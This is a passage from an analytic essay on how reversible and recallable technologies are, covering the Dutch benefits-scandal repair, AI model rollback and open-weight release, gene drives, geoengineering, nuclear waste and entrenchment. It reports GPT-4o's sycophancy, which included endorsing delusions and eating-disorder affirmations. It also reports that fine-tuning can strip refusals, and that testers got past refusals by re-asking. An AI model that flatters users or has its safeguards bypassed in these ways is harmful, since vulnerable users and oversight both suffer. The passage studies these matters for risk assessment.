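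*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, by the responsible state secretary, Palmen (2026), gives the fullest official figures, as of the end of 2025. By then 69,577 parents had applied, and the recovery agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each. About 61% received no more than the guaranteed minimum of €30,000.

Tracing went slowly because the state relied on parents to come forward, which they could do until the end of 2023. By April 2021 it had received 31,325 applications and completed 1,607 full assessments. By the end of 2025 it had finished all but about 360, which included cases where it could not reach the parents or did not know their address. The quick initial check was also unreliable. It missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised.

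A related scheme covers people whom the authority treated unfairly over other benefits, such as rent and healthcare allowances. They don't have to apply, because good records already tell the agency who they are. By the end of 2025, the agency had paid about 4,800 people whom the authority had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence.

Stopping the harm took a long time in at least some cases. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports a court judgment about a mother from whom the authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000, part of it rightly. From 2017 to 2022, a seizure of her wages left her with €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. She said she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

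The state did better at restoring money. Every recognised parent has now been repaid the benefit that was wrongly reclaimed, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government notice. In an answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government told parliament that, for parents whose debts arose in the same period, it had nearly finished cancelling what they owed to public bodies (98%) and paying their arrears to private creditors (97%).

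Redress has been the weakest part of the recovery. The standard award includes damages of 25% of the amount wrongly taken, plus €500 for worry for each half-year that the problems lasted. It does not try to measure what an individual family lost. Parents who lost a house, a job or their health can claim for additional damage. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

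Around 9,000 of these parents were waiting for a committee that assesses actual damage case by case. At its pace of about 600 cases a year, the committee would have needed another 15 years. The government asked the parents to switch to one of two faster routes that pay standard sums, which inevitably give some families too little and others too much. By July the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) was responding to questions prompted by press reports of possible overpayment.

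Courts are supposed to help when an agency is too slow, but here they have struggled. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that decisions on actual damage had completely stalled and that fines did not speed them up, so it stopped imposing them. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court disagreed and kept its own fines, because without them parents have no way to enforce a judgment. But that court gave the agency 66 weeks on top of the 52 the law allows, so parents could wait more than two years before a fine of €50 a day began.

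The repair operation has also made errors that need correcting. Most payments after a full assessment came so late that the state owed statutory interest on them. It then fell behind on the interest, and moved €60 million of it from its 2025 budget to 2026. Parents won at least partly in 37% of the formal decisions on their objections.

Palmen put the whole operation's budget at €11.3 billion. According to official answers on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government then expected to need at most €11.6 billion. The lower figure is about €258,000 per recognised parent, more than six times the average award. The rest pays for costs including debts, additional damage, payments to children and former partners, and nearly 1,900 full-time staff at the recovery agency alone.

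The government wants to have made an offer by the end of 2027 to everyone entitled to additional compensation, but by September 2026 that target was in doubt. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the foundation most claimants choose was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675. From October 2026 to the end of 2027, the current rate would yield 4,500 completed cases, while the required rate would yield about 10,100. The rules are not settled either. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines.

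The limits of the repair are clearest for the children. By the end of 2025 the agency had paid 115,368 children of affected parents a fixed sum of up to €10,000, depending on age. In the case of the mother whose wages were seized, the court held that these sums are a helping hand, not compensation for what a child suffered, and that the state was liable to her three children. It called the family exceptional, so most other children cannot rely on the ruling. The authorities also took children from some affected families into care. Payments cannot restore the years these families spent apart, whatever part the debts played in each case.

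With a deadline of one year, the harm was irreversible for nearly everyone, including parents who later got all their money back.

The scandal also shows that reversibility depends on how many people an error reaches at once. An office that can investigate 600 families' cases a year could put things right for 50 families within a few weeks, but if 9,000 are waiting, the last family waits 15 years. This matters especially for automated systems, which can make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Assessors should therefore compare the capacity for repair with the largest batch of errors the system could plausibly produce, rather than with the usual number of complaints.

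### Rich and poor settings

Maersk had a great deal of help. Its security chief could speak to Microsoft's chief executive during the crisis, and Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes a joint British, Dutch and Indian team that checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. A small freight company hit by the same malware could not have paid for any of this, and it might have closed if it had lost its customer records. Because the malware would have been the same, the difference in reversibility would come entirely from the victims' resources.

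Governments also differ in their capacity to repair harm. The Netherlands can budget €11.3 billion to repair one scandal. A poorer state that made the same errors might apologise, annul the decisions and repay the money over a decade, or never repay it. Capacity also varies within a country, where a claimant with savings can wait six weeks for her arrears but one without savings has a recovery window of a few days.

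But money does not guarantee recovery. The Netherlands, though wealthy, could not supply several hundred experienced lawyers at short notice. Its recovery agency had funds for more senior lawyers but could hardly find any to hire. By January 2026, 20,632 parents had signed up for subsidised legal help and 254 lawyers were taking part, about one for every 81 parents.

Some simpler systems recover better than expensive ones. A village clinic that keeps paper records can go on treating patients when its computer fails, whereas a modern hospital may have to send ambulances elsewhere. Maersk's surviving records were on a machine that had dropped off the network. Reversibility should therefore be scored by whether each of the five links exists in the place concerned and can cope with the likely load, rather than by national income.

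### Evidence that recovery works

Operators often support a claim of reversibility by pointing to a backup, but the claim is weak if they have never tried to restore anything from it. Until they try, they won't know whether the file is incomplete or damaged, whether the only person who knew the password has left, or whether restoration takes nine days when it must be finished in two.

A backup that works only 90% of the time will usually pass a single test, so one success is weak evidence of high reliability. It would pass 29 tests in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. An operator who wants to claim better than 90% reliability with the usual 95% confidence therefore needs 29 successful tests and no failures. Few organisations test a full restoration that many times, so most such claims rest partly on judgement.

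Recovery tests are of little use if they are run under the wrong conditions. Retrieving one deleted file during normal operations is little evidence that staff could rebuild the network after an attack. A better test would have staff restore the system on clean machines, without the company's own login service, email or internal phone directory, and would measure how long they take. If the controllers on Maersk's main network held its only copies of the login records, a test like this would have revealed the problem before the attack that cost the company $250 million.

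Institutions can hold similar rehearsals. A welfare agency could pick 200 closed cases at random, suppose it had decided them all wrongly, and see how many of the people it could still reach within two weeks. If it reaches 150, it can trace about 75% of them. It could also divide the largest plausible batch of errors by the number of appeals its staff can decide in a month, to estimate how many months the appeals would take. Neither exercise would be expensive, and an assessor would learn more from either than from a written procedure.

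### Writing the infrastructure into the rating

If reversibility depends on infrastructure, a rating that says only "reversible" is incomplete. For the claims software, a useful rating might say that Agency A can restore stopped payments within ten days, for up to 2,000 claimants at a time, as long as it keeps decision logs for two years and can make payments from a separate system. These conditions can be checked. If the agency later deletes its logs to save storage, the rating no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

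The EU's AI Act partly accounts for the infrastructure that recovery depends on, since it requires regulators to consider the available technical solutions when they assess whether an outcome can be reversed. The undo functions that developers build for AI agents also depend on this infrastructure, because they help only where the other systems involved will accept a reversal. Recovery also requires a way to decide what people are owed. The Dutch state was technically able to pay every parent on any day it chose, but it lacked a quick and fair way to decide who should get how much.

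Critics could object that rating a technology's reversibility by local conditions penalises places with weak institutions. Suppose a diagnostic tool counts as reversible in Rotterdam, where a patient can get a second opinion within a week, and irreversible in a rural district with one doctor. The tool may then face stricter rules in the district, or its maker may not bother to sell it there. Yet people there may need it more, since many would otherwise get no diagnosis. Assessors from rich countries would in effect be telling poor countries that they are not ready for useful technology.

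This objection is serious and partly right. A stricter tier has drawbacks, and those who set the rules should compare the tool with what patients would otherwise have, which may be nothing. But a rating that ignored the lack of a second doctor would hide the risk from the patients least protected against it, without making misdiagnosis any easier to correct. Patients should at least know about the risk if they or their government decide to accept it.

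The best reply is that when a rating lists the infrastructure recovery depends on, people can see what is missing, and someone can often supply it. The maker of the diagnostic tool could pay for remote second opinions as a condition of sale, or keep a fund for injured patients. The district could begin with treatments that a doctor can safely stop, and leave surgical decisions until later. Once what was missing is in place, the rating should change, even if the district is no richer.

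The reply works less well for redress. A supplier can install an offline backup in an afternoon, but it cannot create an independent court, and people in a country without one will face a worse rating through no fault of their own. Assessors can reduce this unfairness only by weighing the technology's benefits separately and openly. They can at least apply the rule evenly, including to countries with respected institutions. An assessor who had looked only at the reputation of Dutch institutions would have rated a wrongly reclaimed benefit as easy to put right, but a rehearsal with 200 old files might have shown otherwise.

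## Whether a technology can be recalled after release

Whether a technology can be recalled also depends on who controls the infrastructure it needs to keep running. Whoever controls that infrastructure can usually withdraw the technology, as when a company switches off a chatbot that runs in its own data centres. Withdrawal may be impossible if nobody has that control. For example, mosquitoes with an engineered gene can pass it on by breeding with other mosquitoes.

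Recall means withdrawing a technology from use after release. It may leave past harm unrepaired, as with the insulin pumps, and for a few technologies recall is itself dangerous. The table sorts technologies into four types by what keeps them running.

| Type | What keeps it running | Who can stop it | What follows if they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run centrally by its maker | The maker's own machines | The maker, or a government that can compel it | New harm stops within days | ChatGPT |
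| Copied to many holders | Any suitable computer | Each holder, for one copy | The other copies still work | Downloadable AI models |
| Self-propagating | Reproduction | Perhaps nobody | Some of the change remains | Gene drives |
| Needing constant upkeep | A steady supply of money, labour and material | Whoever pays for it, or an accident | The harm it was holding back returns | Solar geoengineering |

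A technology that can be recalled may later become impossible to recall. If thieves steal the weights of a centrally run AI model, its maker can no longer recall it, because the thieves can run their copy on their own machines. Assessors therefore need to know both where the model runs today and how well its maker guards the weights.

### A chatbot that its maker runs

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation),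 which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that all free users had the old version of GPT-4o back and that paying users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI spent three of them finding the fault.

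OpenAI had missed the fault before launch because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses these ratings to judge its trials. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault.

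OpenAI could recall the update easily because it ran every copy of the model and had kept the old version as a fallback. The update had also been live for only a few days, too short a time for many people to come to depend on it. Such dependence can make even a centrally run technology hard to withdraw.

OpenAI's rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had with ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Someone who really had the disorder might have eaten less as a result. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, so if one in 100,000 acted on a harmful answer,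 about 5,000 people would have done so.

OpenAI's account describes no attempt to find these people. OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs who had received a bad answer, but not who had then stopped taking a medicine or left a job. It handled two of the five links well, detecting the fault and stopping it, but did hardly any tracing, restoring or redress.

Central control is also more limited than it seems, because other companies can train their own models on a centrally run model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a common belief that Chinese laboratories have made great leaps this way, though several of them deny it. Switching off the original model if it turned out to be dangerous would not affect any model that had learned from it.

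### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, and deleting the original does not remove the downloaded copies. If 10,000 people have the file and 99.9% of them delete it, ten copies remain, and any of the ten holders can put the model back online. By contrast, a manufacturer that collected 99.9% of its faulty insulin pumps would have removed nearly all the danger, because the remaining pumps cannot be copied the way a file can.

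*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of the tasks in AISI's cyberattack tests, the testers simply asked again a few times.

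Copies of a released model still need computers to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The hardware for running a model looks like a weak chokepoint. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 in computing with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year.

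OpenAI faced the problem of recall in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Testing the models only as released would have shown little about their risks, since an attacker could retrain them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the models as an attacker might. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

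The researchers first trained the larger model to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, with practice hacking challenges. They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 throughout, and without hints neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks.

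According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The answer to the first question was no. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do little after publication.

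The study was a serious attempt to find the worst case, but it could only use methods available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that better ones might have drawn out more ability. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same while attackers' methods improve, whereas the developer of a closed model can retest and restrict it when somebody finds a better way to misuse it.

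#### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities. AISI found that leading open models in 2026 matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind in early December.

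These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Tom's Hardware suggests that limits on chips and distillation could push Chinese models, many of which are open, up to nine months behind.

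Even nine months is short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. If its defences need a year of work and the lag is five months, it will be exposed for seven months. Evidence of the danger now goes beyond test scores. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

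#### Whether only the added risk counts

The argument for putting open-weight models in a stricter tier is that mistakes are harder to correct after release. OpenAI could withdraw a bad update to a hosted model within days. If it had underestimated the risks of gpt-oss, it could have done almost nothing, so it needed to be more confident before release than if it had kept the same model on its own servers.

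Supporters of open release reply that assessors should count only the risk a model adds to what is already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one makes little difference, even if nobody can recall it. The lag between closed models and equally capable open ones gives a rough measure of the added risk. Suppose misuse would cause £2 million of expected harm a month once anyone could download a model as capable as the best closed ones, and a company publishes such a model today. If an equally good open model would have appeared in three months anyway, the company has added about £6 million of harm. With a nine-month lag, it has added £18 million. On this view, the company is responsible only for making such a model available sooner, even though the release is permanent.

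I think this reply is right about a single release, as long as the forecast is right.

If no equally good open model appeared for three years, the added harm would be £72 million, and the company could not recall its model. Each developer can also justify a release by saying that somebody else would soon have published something similar.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, the best open model scores 80, and every new release adds three points. Each developer can truthfully say it has added little, yet the seventh release passes 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

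Open release also has benefits that a recallable model cannot fully match. AISI notes that users can run open models privately and adapt them, and that no provider can change or withdraw a model that users have built on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, whom the article also quotes, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

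A sensible rule would combine a fixed ceiling with a comparison to other available models. Developers would not publish a model that could exceed the ceiling after determined retraining, regardless of what else was available. Below the ceiling, the decision would depend on how much risk the release added. OpenAI's two questions roughly follow this rule. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* makes a compatible proposal, that American laboratories publish open models on a schedule once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. A much stricter tier for weak open models would achieve little, especially if it bound only American companies. Raschka puts the best American open model 177 days behind the frontier, 84 days further behind than the best open model from any country.

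### Genes that spread themselves

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than usual. Unlike an AI model, which spreads only when someone who has it decides to copy it, a gene drive spreads on its own. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria and invasive pests.

Animals such as mosquitoes carry two copies of most genes and pass one, at random, to each offspring. An engineered gene on one chromosome therefore normally reaches half of the young. A gene drive includes the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the ordinary gene on the partner chromosome. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so both chromosomes carry it.

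If this copying succeeds with probability $P$, a parent with one copy of the drive passes it to a share $(1+P)/2$ of its offspring. With $P = 0.5$ that is 75%, and with $P = 0.9$ it is 95%. The drive may also make its carriers less likely to survive or breed. If $f$ is their reproductive success compared with wild animals, a rare drive tends to spread when

$$f(1+P) > 1$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $P = 0.5$, the left side is 1.35, so while the drive is rare, its frequency grows by about 35% each generation and is about twenty times higher after ten generations. An equally harmful ordinary gene would fall to about a third of its original frequency in that time. An ordinary harmful gene therefore tends to disappear without intervention, but a drive can spread even though it harms the animals that carry it.

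Sometimes the cell repairs the cut badly, leaving a mutation that the drive cannot cut again. Some scientists hoped that this resistance would contain an escaped drive. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a model that included chance events. They simulated releasing 15 engineered animals into a population of 500, with a drive that reduced its carriers' reproductive success by 10%. Resistance eventually stopped the drive from reaching every animal, but by then, on average, most of the population had been permanently changed and carried either the drive or the resistant mutations it had created.

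Noble and colleagues simulated five linked populations of 100 animals and released a gene drive in one. With moderately efficient drives, one migrant every two generations was enough to make escape to another population almost certain. The model is simplified and leaves out much of the local ecology. It also covers only drives that alter a population. A drive designed to shrink a population might die out locally before it reached the next one.

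The harm a released gene drive could do depends greatly on where it spreads. New Zealand wants to eliminate its possums, rats and stoats by 2050. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) reports that the country has considered using gene drives and warns that they could spread by accident. Possums are a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a drive that succeeded in New Zealand could cause a serious loss if a few stowaways carried it to Australia.

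Some gene drives are designed to limit their own spread. In a split drive, the engineer puts the cutting tool and the rest of the drive in separate places in the genome. The cutting tool is inherited in the ordinary way and gradually disappears, after which the drive can no longer copy itself. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it dies out, and then the others die out in turn.

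*Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies another approach, in which a drive spreads only once it is common enough. A few migrants would then fail to establish it elsewhere. It might also be possible to recall such a drive by releasing wild animals. For example, if the drive must be in at least 30% of animals to spread and 500 out of 1,000 carry it, releasing 700 wild animals would lower its share to about 29%, and it should then decline.

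For a drive without these limits, scientists have proposed releasing a second one, a reversal drive, to cut out the engineered gene. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would replace the population again instead of restoring the original. The CRISPR system would remain in the gene pool, along with more synthetic DNA. The second drive would also have to catch up with the first, and could not bring back animals that had died in the meantime. At best, the reversal would restore only the insects' function in the ecosystem.

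### Cooling that has to continue

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The method that has received the most attention would use aircraft to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. It would not be easy to recall, even though the particles fall out within a few years, because they would only mask the warming from greenhouse gases. If the spraying stopped, most of the masked warming would return quickly, which climate scientists call termination shock.

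In earlier simulations, the climate warmed up to ten times as fast after a sudden stop to geoengineering as it would have otherwise, according to *Geoengineering could have animals running for their lives*. Most species could not move fast enough to keep up, researchers said in the University of Maryland's *Unsustained Geoengineering Could Have Animals ‘Running’ for Their Lives*.

The danger of suddenly stopping a solar geoengineering programme depends on how much warming it masks. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) notes that about half of the eventual temperature response occurs within ten years. If people can tolerate an extra 0.2°C per decade, a programme that masks 0.4°C or less could therefore stop abruptly without a shock. Stopping one that masks 1°C could add about 0.5°C in the first decade, on top of any warming already under way.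 To keep the added warming to 0.2°C per decade, its operators would have to phase it out over 50 years.

A small cooling programme could be recalled at any time, but it would become harder to stop if its operators kept increasing the cooling to offset rising emissions. An assessor who rated the programme only at launch would miss that change.

Parker and Irvine nevertheless think that people have exaggerated the risk. In most simulations, the spraying stops instantly and never resumes. But about 92% of the particles would still be aloft after a month, and more than half after eight months, so governments would have at least some months to repair the system or start a spare one. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* puts the limit at a year or two. The initial equipment would cost about $50 billion at the high end of current estimates, so several large countries could afford a complete duplicate.

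This argument is convincing for a terrorist attack or a technical fault, but less so for a world war or a general economic collapse, which could disable the main system, the spare and the governments that pay for both. The rapid warming would then come when people were least able to cope with it. Parker and Irvine themselves make an exception for the most extreme catastrophes.

### Buried waste that someone may want back

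Engineers who bury nuclear waste can choose how long the repository will need upkeep. While it stays open, people can inspect the waste and remove it, but somebody has to guard the site, ventilate it and pump out water. Once the engineers seal it, the rock and the barriers are supposed to keep the waste safe without upkeep.

French law has dealt with reversibility since 1991, so Andra, the French nuclear waste agency, has had to take it seriously. *Reversibility and retrievability, a proposal for an international scale* (Dumont, Hoorelbeke and Ouzounian, 2009) sets out the agency's idea for comparing how easily people could recover waste at different stages. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) distinguishes the ability to reverse a decision from the ability to recover the waste.

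The agency's retrievability scale has six levels. At the first, the waste is in a store, and at the second it is in an underground disposal cell. Workers seal the cell at the third level, the surrounding zone at the fourth and the whole repository at the fifth. The sixth is the distant future, when the containers have decayed. Retrieval becomes harder and more expensive at each level. At the second, workers can largely reverse the steps they used to put the waste in, but at the fifth they would have to dig new access tunnels.

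As a waste repository is filled and sealed, the waste becomes safer without upkeep but harder to retrieve, so a repository cannot do well on both counts at once. Keeping the waste easy to retrieve helps a later generation, which may find a use for it or a better way to treat it. But that generation also has to keep paying for guards and pumps, and a war or a bankrupt government could leave the tunnels open and untended.

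The UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) favours sealing repositories. Its *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal* defines disposal as burial 200 to 1,000 metres down with no intention of retrieving the waste after closure, and recommends achieving this as soon as practicable while keeping public confidence. For waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, sealing seems the better default. Giving an open repository a lower risk tier simply because people could still empty it would favour the design that depends most on their continued attention.

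## How reliance reduces the ability to change course

Most technologies gradually become harder to withdraw as people buy equipment for them, build other things around them and forget how they managed before. Scholars of technology call this growth of investment, habit and dependence entrenchment. It raises the exit cost, which is the cost of withdrawing a technology that has proved harmful. Engineers who seal a nuclear repository, by contrast, do so deliberately and know the day on which the waste became harder to retrieve.

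### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today anyone can measure the pollution, but cars are very hard to change.

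Collingridge assumed that people would make mistakes even with better forecasting, so he looked for ways to limit the damage and make mistakes easier to correct. He called a decision corrigible, or easy to correct, if a mistake would do little damage and people would discover it and put it right quickly and cheaply. He advised anyone deciding in ignorance to prefer corrigible decisions, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep options open. He regarded these as the same advice. If nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he recommended the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails.

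Collingridge admitted that corrigibility adds expense. A hospital that rents scan-reading software by the month can drop it at any time, but it may pay more per scan than a hospital that buys the software outright. Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much it is worth spending on corrigibility. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the problem might be so urgent that solving it has to come before flexibility. Croy's more modest rule is that developers should always include some corrigible designs among those they pursue.

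Collingridge's case studies, which include nuclear power and the US space shuttle, provide part of the answer to Croy. Genus and Stirling's 2018 reassessment, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, lists the warning signs he drew from them: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An assessor can check all of these before anyone knows what harm a technology will do. They help to rank two designs by how hard each would be to correct, but not to decide how much extra to pay for the one that is easier to correct.

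Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with his remedies. They also note that he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions against powerful opponents. They consider his preference for small steps poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large and rapid changes.

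### How entrenchment grows

Sunk investment makes it rational to keep a technology that nobody would choose if they were starting again. Suppose a hospital buys scan-reading software for £4 million and pays £500,000 a year to run it. A rival product costs the same to buy but £400,000 a year to run, so it would have been £1 million cheaper over ten years. After the purchase, however, keeping the software for ten years costs £5 million, while switching costs £8 million. If the software turns out to harm patients, switching saves the hospital money only if the harm costs it more than £3 million.

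Complementary systems make a technology harder to abandon. Croy explains that developed technologies depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A hospital, for example, may have rewritten its referral forms, booking system and staff rotas to suit its software. Investment can also create the demand that seems to justify it, which Collingridge called the hedging circle. An electricity company builds extra power stations in case demand grows, customers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, and the company concludes that its forecast was right.

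Increasing returns to adoption mean that a technology becomes more useful to each user as others take it up. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the effect in 1989. In a small version of his model, hospitals choose one at a time between two systems for exchanging patient records, A and B. Half of them prefer A, and each earlier user of a system adds half a point to its value. For a hospital that prefers A, the values are

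$$V_A = 10 + 0.5\,n_A \qquad V_B = 7 + 0.5\,n_B$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier users. For the other hospitals, the 10 and the 7 change places. A hospital that prefers B will still choose A if $7 + 0.5\,n_A > 10 + 0.5\,n_B$, which happens when A is more than six users ahead. So once either system leads by seven, every later hospital chooses it. If the hospitals arrive in random order, this takes 49 choices on average, and the winner depends on who happened to choose early.

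Now suppose that A has a fault. At launch, a fault that cost each user more than 3 points would have sent every hospital to B. When A leads by 80 users to 20, a new hospital that prefers A gets 50 points from A and 17 from B, so the fault would have to cost more than 33 points to drive it away. A fault that cost 10 points would not persuade any hospital to leave by itself. Yet a hospital would get at least 57 points from B if the other 100 all used it, compared with 40 from the faulty A. Leaving aside the cost of moving, they would all gain by switching together. (The lock-in depends on every extra user adding value. If only the first ten did so, both systems would usually survive.)

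Organised interests grow up around a successful technology. Its makers and the experts who advise them have reasons to defend it. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that such dogmatic defence flourishes where scrutiny is weak or secret. One of their examples is Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, who was also medical adviser to the company that sold lead additives for petrol. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

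Finally, an organisation can lose its fallback, the older way of doing the task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Spending money restores the fallback only slowly. A hospital that has let its radiologists go can advertise for more immediately, but training one takes years.

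### Whether doctors lose skills to AI

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres left it off on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

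In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about 0.06 per examination, but the doctors found only about 90 of these in total, too few to rule out a decline.

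The centres' workload changed, as well as their use of AI, between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for withdrawal time (how long the doctor spends looking while pulling the camera out), which could make a large difference.

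The examinations with AI also make it less certain that AI caused the whole drop in unassisted detection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower share than they had found without help a few months earlier, although such tools raise detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case AI may not explain the whole drop. Or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not they were using AI. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

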